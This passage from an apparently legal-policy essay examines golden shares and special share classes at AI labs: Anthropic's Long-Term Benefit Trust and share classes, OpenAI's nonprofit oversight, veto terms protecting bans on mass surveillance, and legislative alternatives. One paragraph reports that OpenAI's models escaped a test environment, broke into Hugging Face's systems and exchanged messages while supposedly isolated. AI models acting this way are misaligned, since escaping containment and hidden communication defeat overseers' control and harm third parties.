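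The government could cite this ruling to argue that national security also displaces its duties to a lab's private shareholders. But the judges relied heavily on the emergency, which they described as the worst financial crisis of modern times, and limited their ruling to that suit. Government stakes now have a different purpose. In February 2026, a speaker on Columbia Law School's podcast *Beyond Unprecedented* described them as part of the ordinary policy toolkit. A government that bought half of a lab in calm times would have a weaker claim to the exemption, and no court appears to have decided whether it would qualify.

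The two AIG suits together took more than five years. A lab in a dispute over surveillance could not wait that long, and by the end its model would be several generations out of date.

### What legal scholars say about the recent stakes

Lawyers who have written about the U.S. Steel and Intel deals mostly ask whether the government may acquire such stakes and how it might misuse them. The most favorable analysis, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, concludes that none of the golden share's terms seems to violate the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from requiring someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit.

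The same reasoning would make some terms risky in a lab's case. A golden share that barred the lab from criticizing the government would clearly touch a constitutional right, and a veto over its lawsuits might too. A veto over its usage policy is harder to judge because of the question Lin left open. The article also points out that officers or employees might be able to sue if a term violated their own rights, which could matter if the board had signed away the company's objections. But for deals that go through foreign investment review, the only binding court decision on the review's legal limits confirms only that companies can bring due process claims. Whether they can raise other constitutional objections is unsettled.

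*The Shareholder President* focuses more on the risk posed by who the shareholder is. When the government took stakes in 2008 and 2009, Congress set up oversight bodies, and regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission had some independence from the White House. The article gives the example of a president who holds a stake in a chemical company on the government's behalf and orders the regulator to stop investigating it. It also cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who argue that sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent, makes it hard for other shareholders to challenge a government that favors itself.

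Tierney doubts that the Intel deal was lawful. The CHIPS Act authorized grants, not share purchases, and Congress did not adopt an amendment from Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required equity in return. Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration could declare the deal void. Tierney also cites a lawyer, Peter Harrell, who thinks the government has plausible authority to take stakes more often than it has in the past.

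None of these papers applies the Lebron test to the companies it discusses, probably because the government holds too few board seats at U.S. Steel and Intel for the question to arise. The question would arise at a lab whose board the government could elect, and the lab's lawyers would have no close precedent to cite.

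## Could a golden share be written to protect refusals?

A golden share gives its holder only the vetoes in its terms, so a government could write one that can be used only to keep a lab's restrictions in place. The lab could tighten its rules freely but would need the holder's consent to loosen them. This would be nearly the opposite of the U.S. Steel share, which lets its holder stop the company from ending work. How well such a share protected refusals would depend mostly on who held it, because the government asking a lab to drop a ban might also be the one whose consent is needed.

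### The best case for a public holder

Labs can loosen their own promises without asking anyone. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, the older policy OpenAI uses to decide when a model is safe to release. The new framework omits the older policy's instruction to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. An official who held a veto, but no shares whose value depended on the next release, could have objected.

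A veto could also help a lab in a negotiation. Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop two bans, and Amodei could have agreed at any moment. A chief executive who needs someone else's consent can truthfully say he cannot give way, which makes threatening him less useful. The ministry would have to persuade the veto holder instead, which takes longer and probably leaves a written record.

The share would also bind a new owner, who could buy the lab but could not loosen its policies without the holder's consent.

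Pressure from existing investors can be hard to resist. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Those directors had the legal power to fire him, but the company depended on employees and investors who could take their work and money elsewhere. Investors could not remove a government shareholder as easily, but the government could not stop engineers from leaving.

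A public director could also warn regulators. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. But an OpenAI team had noticed as early as May that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages. A director who regularly questioned the testing staff might have heard about this, whereas Volkswagen's state directors waited for managers to report. Directors normally have to keep a company's secrets, so the share's terms would need to explicitly allow this one to speak to a regulator.

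None of these benefits requires the state to hold the golden share. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given special shares to private bodies for similar reasons.

### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the share sale, divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
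|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

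The Class T and Class F shares pay nothing, so they give their holders only power. New stock cannot dilute the founders' share of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A holders. The founders lose their share once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave.

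One of the trust's five seats was empty in late October. The four trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes measures meant to keep trustees from having any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

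*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust chooses directors but has no authority over daily management or strategy. It therefore cannot veto a contract. If a future chief executive agreed to drop the ban on mass domestic surveillance, the trustees could replace a majority of the directors, and the new board could order management to restore the ban. But by then the ministry might already have the model on its own systems.

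A board majority also depends on the seats being filled. In early October, before the share sale, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left three trust directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

#### How others could change the trust

A public list of trustees does not show how secure their position is. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust as a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. A supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, which the article presents as a "failsafe" for investors. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have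 held enough of its stock for long enough.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued from these terms that the trust might have little real power. The charter in force before the share sale gave stockholders no way to override the trust, according to loops, who inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

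The trustees are therefore fairly safe from outside investors, and less safe from the people who run the company. This hardly mattered for a refusal like the one in February 2026, because the founders themselves were refusing, but it would matter if they changed their minds.

Anthropic also plans to split its board into three groups with three-year terms when the founders' share ends, a structure that slows hostile takeovers, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

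#### What a government could buy

These shares would leave a government with a small stake very little power. A government with 5% of the Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the general votes and no say over the trust's majority.

The Sanders bill would be different because it takes half of every class of shares. Anthropic would presumably have to issue a second Class T share and a second Class F share. The federal commission would then hold 50% of the general votes, made up of half of the founders' 50.1% and half of the public's 49.9%. It would also have one of the two votes for the trust's directors, so the commission and the trust would have to agree to elect or remove them.

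### OpenAI's nonprofit and two attorneys general

OpenAI's equivalent is also called Class N stock, though at OpenAI that class chooses the whole board. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds it and has the sole power to appoint the directors of the for-profit company. Public officials had a hand in this arrangement. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted a list of conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set them out:

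- On safety and security issues, the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend every board meeting of the for-profit.
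- The for-profit needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, to sell material assets and, with narrow exceptions, to create shares that vote on directors.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a material cut in the rights of its own stock.

These conditions would limit a federal golden share. If the share carried a vote for directors, the nonprofit would have to approve it and give California advance notice.

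The nonprofit's board could also decide on its own to give up the nonprofit's stock. Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The agreement gives the attorney general notice of the listed changes but no veto over them, though the notice leaves time to go to court. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

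California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, who do not report to the president or the Pentagon. OpenAI therefore already has public overseers who are independent of its largest potential military customer, even though neither state owns shares in the company.

#### Does the committee use its power?

When the restructuring took effect, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence to the contrary. He testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of corporate form, that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases without pushback, and that its questions had delayed other models.

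Not For Private Gain still doubts the nonprofit's oversight. It found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board in September also sat on the for-profit board they were supposed to supervise. A month before its late-October deadline, OpenAI had not named a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit is the part that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization.

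The committee's power over military uses is less certain than its power over releases. If dropping a ban on mass surveillance is a "safety and security issue", OpenAI's directors must ignore the lost revenue, and the committee has a contractual right of approval. If the ban is an ordinary contract term, neither rule applies. The California agreement does not settle this. OpenAI has also not said whether the committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon, which Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose.

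### Shares that only block

Neither lab has a share with a veto over loosening the usage policy, which is the protection that would help refusals most. European companies offer a closer model. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave a 1% share to the Purpose Foundation. The foundation can veto a sale of the company or a change to the rules that keep its owners from taking out the profits, but it does not choose managers or decide strategy. A lab could give a foundation a similar share and extend the veto to any loosening of the usage policy.

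The founding documents of such a body matter as much as the share. Meta set up a Delaware purpose trust to support the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Under a deed published by the Oversight Board (2023), the trustees can amend the trust agreement only with the consent of both Meta and a corporate trustee. A lab that copied this clause could veto any amendment meant to strengthen the body.

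### Four possible holders

Suppose a lab's golden share requires the holder's consent before the lab loosens any use restriction. A new chief executive, under pressure from the defense ministry, wants to drop the ban on mass domestic surveillance and asks the holder to agree.

| Holder | Who can waive the veto? | Who can remove the holder? | Who can sue over a waiver? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
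| President or minister | The president or minister alone | Voters, or the legislature by impeachment or a confidence vote | Almost nobody | The ban falls at once |
| Independent agency | A majority of its members | The president, for cause or perhaps at will | People who can prove that the waiver harmed them | The ban lasts until the membership changes |
| Trust with public appointees | A majority of trustees | A court, for misconduct | Anyone the trust agreement names | The ban probably lasts |
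| Court-supervised foundation | Its board, with a court's approval | A court, at the attorney general's request | The attorney general | The ban probably lasts longest |

If the president held the golden share, he would decide whether to approve his own defense secretary's request to lift a restriction. He could consent with one signature, and sovereign immunity would make a lawsuit difficult. The veto would then protect restrictions only from customers the president disliked.

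An agency is safer if its members are protected against dismissal. Members of the Sanders commission would have some protection, but courts may not uphold it. People under secret surveillance would also struggle to prove that a waiver had harmed them, so their right to sue would do little to protect them.

A trust's independence depends on who appoints its trustees. If five trustees served five-year terms, with one term ending each year, a president who filled every vacancy would have a majority by the third year of his term. If, for example, two state attorneys general, a scientific academy, a court and the lab's employees each appointed one trustee, no single official could control the trust. Anthropic's one-year terms would be dangerous if the government appointed the trustees, because it could replace them all within a year. One-year terms are less risky when the trustees choose their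 own successors.

A foundation under court supervision would be the hardest for a federal ministry to influence, and the OpenAI arrangement is already close to one. But if California's state police wanted to buy AI for surveillance, California's attorney general would have a conflict of interest much like the president's. Giving enforcement rights to two states, as OpenAI's conditions do, reduces that risk.

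### What the terms would have to include

A share that protected refusals could have terms like these:

1. The lab needs written consent before it allows any customer a use that its policy forbids, whether it changes the policy, grants an exception or adopts a second policy.
2. The lab can tighten a restriction, suspend a customer or end a contract without consent.
3. The holder cannot require the lab to supply anyone.
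4. The holder must answer within 21 days and give written reasons, for a consent as well as a refusal.
5. The lab, its shareholders and a named public official can challenge the answer in court.
6. The people who exercise the veto serve one fixed term, and the share lapses after ten years unless the lab and the holder both renew it.

The second and third terms distinguish this share from those in Embraer and U.S. Steel. The deadline and the written reasons come from the Belgian energy shares that a court upheld.

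If the holder did not answer within the 21 days, the lab could have the right to ask a judge for a decision. Belgium's rule that silence means consent would not work here, because a holder who wanted to please the defense ministry could waive the veto by not answering. If silence meant refusal, the holder could block a change without explaining why.

The first term needs a clear test for whether a change loosens the policy. For use restrictions, the test can be whether the change permits any use that the old wording banned. Replacing "no mass surveillance" with "no unlawful mass surveillance" would count as loosening, because it permits lawful mass surveillance. Exceptions would also have to count, since Anthropic's public policy lets the company write different terms for some government customers.

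Safety commitments are harder to protect with a veto, because switching to a better test can look like loosening the commitment. A veto also cannot make a lab write a missing rule. For example, by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework for 17 months, although the framework promises a review at least once a year. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had judged that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities before the framework set out any safeguards for that level.

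A veto that only prevents labs from loosening restrictions could also make them more cautious about adopting new ones, because a chief executive who knows that a restriction may be permanent will write a narrower one, or none. The share could exempt each new restriction from the veto for its first year, so that the lab could withdraw it if it blocked harmless work.

The share would need to give investors a limited right to sue. Now that Anthropic is listed, Delaware law lets investors with $2 million of its stock, roughly a millionth of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, sue over its public benefit duties. An equally low threshold for the share would let a few investors who wanted military revenue challenge every refusal to waive. The share could let investors challenge only whether the holder followed the procedure, and let the public official also challenge the holder's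 reasons.

### When the holder has other interests

A government can waive its own veto, even if the golden share is well written. The share's terms could require a second consent from outside the executive branch whenever the customer is a government body. But a president determined to help the Pentagon could still surrender the share, unless its terms forbade that.

A government could also use the veto to get something unrelated. Labs often want to loosen rules for harmless reasons, such as letting security companies test their own systems for weaknesses. If the president had to approve each change, he could offer to approve one if the lab dropped the surveillance ban, much as Israel bargained with ZIM's buyers. Requiring the president to give reasons that concern only the change under review would let the lab sue if it could prove he made such an offer.

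A private guardian avoids these conflicts but raises a stronger form of Thayer's objection to Anthropic's bans. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it was declining to sell something. A guardian's veto could let a few unelected trustees block a contract for a lawful use that both the ministry and the lab wanted. In a war, 21 days could be far too long.

The share could shorten the deadline to two days in a declared emergency and allow a temporary consent that lapses after a few months. The government could also buy from another lab, but not if one guardian blocks the use at every frontier lab, which is a good reason to have several guardians. A trust can include people who understand defense. Anthropic's has Fontaine, as well as Stubbs, who advises the government on national security. Such trustees lower the risk of a naive refusal, although those close to the Pentagon may also be slower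 to refuse.

The objection about unelected power applies more strongly to the current arrangements than to a blocking share. Sanders and Schneier consider the concentration of power, wealth and control AI's most urgent risk. Surveillance of a whole population used to take thousands of officials, any of whom could refuse or talk to a journalist. A capable model could do most of that work for a handful of people. At Anthropic, seven founders and the trustees (four as of late October) together choose every director, so eleven people decide who governs the company.

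If a golden share only let its holder stop a lab from loosening its usage policy, a small group that wanted to put the model to a harmful use that the policy forbids would need the holder's consent as well as the lab's. The holder could not order the lab to do anything, so a group that gained control of the holder would get only that consent. A state that could elect the lab's board would make such misuse easier, because one more group could then direct the model. In this respect, a golden share over the usage policy would be safer than the 50% stake in the Sanders bill, whoever held it.

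### Putting the limit in law

Congress could ban mass domestic surveillance with AI directly, so that labs would not have to refuse it. The ban would apply to the Pentagon, every lab and any model the government built for itself, so no supplier could win a contract by agreeing to surveillance that a rival had refused. Sanders and Schneier compare AI to cars, medicines and airlines, where the public already expects the government to make companies balance profit with safety.

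A lab could also cite such a law against its own government, as Telenor cited sanctions in Myanmar. The D.C. Circuit's objection that Anthropic had refused an essential contract term would be much weaker if the law forbade that term.

A law that enforces whatever a lab promises may lead labs to promise less. California's safety law, for example, penalizes OpenAI if it breaks its own Frontier Governance Framework, which gives OpenAI a reason to put less in that document than in the Preparedness Framework. A law that specifies the forbidden use does not create this incentive.

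Congress could also protect refusals without banning anything, by amending the 2018 supply chain law to say that insisting on a published contract term is not manipulation. This would reverse the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the law. The Pentagon could still buy elsewhere but could no longer use the law to exclude the lab from other contractors' products. No golden share could give this protection, because a veto over the lab's policies does not stop the government from punishing the lab for them.

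Statutes have weaknesses too. Congress can repeal one by an ordinary vote, agencies may interpret it loosely in secret, and Amodei's complaint about surveillance is that the law has not kept up with AI. A golden share could cover the gap until Congress acts. Its terms could end the veto over a particular use when Congress passes a law that expressly permits or forbids that use. Elected lawmakers would then have the last word over trustees, and a government that wanted to lift the ban would need a public vote instead of a private waiver.
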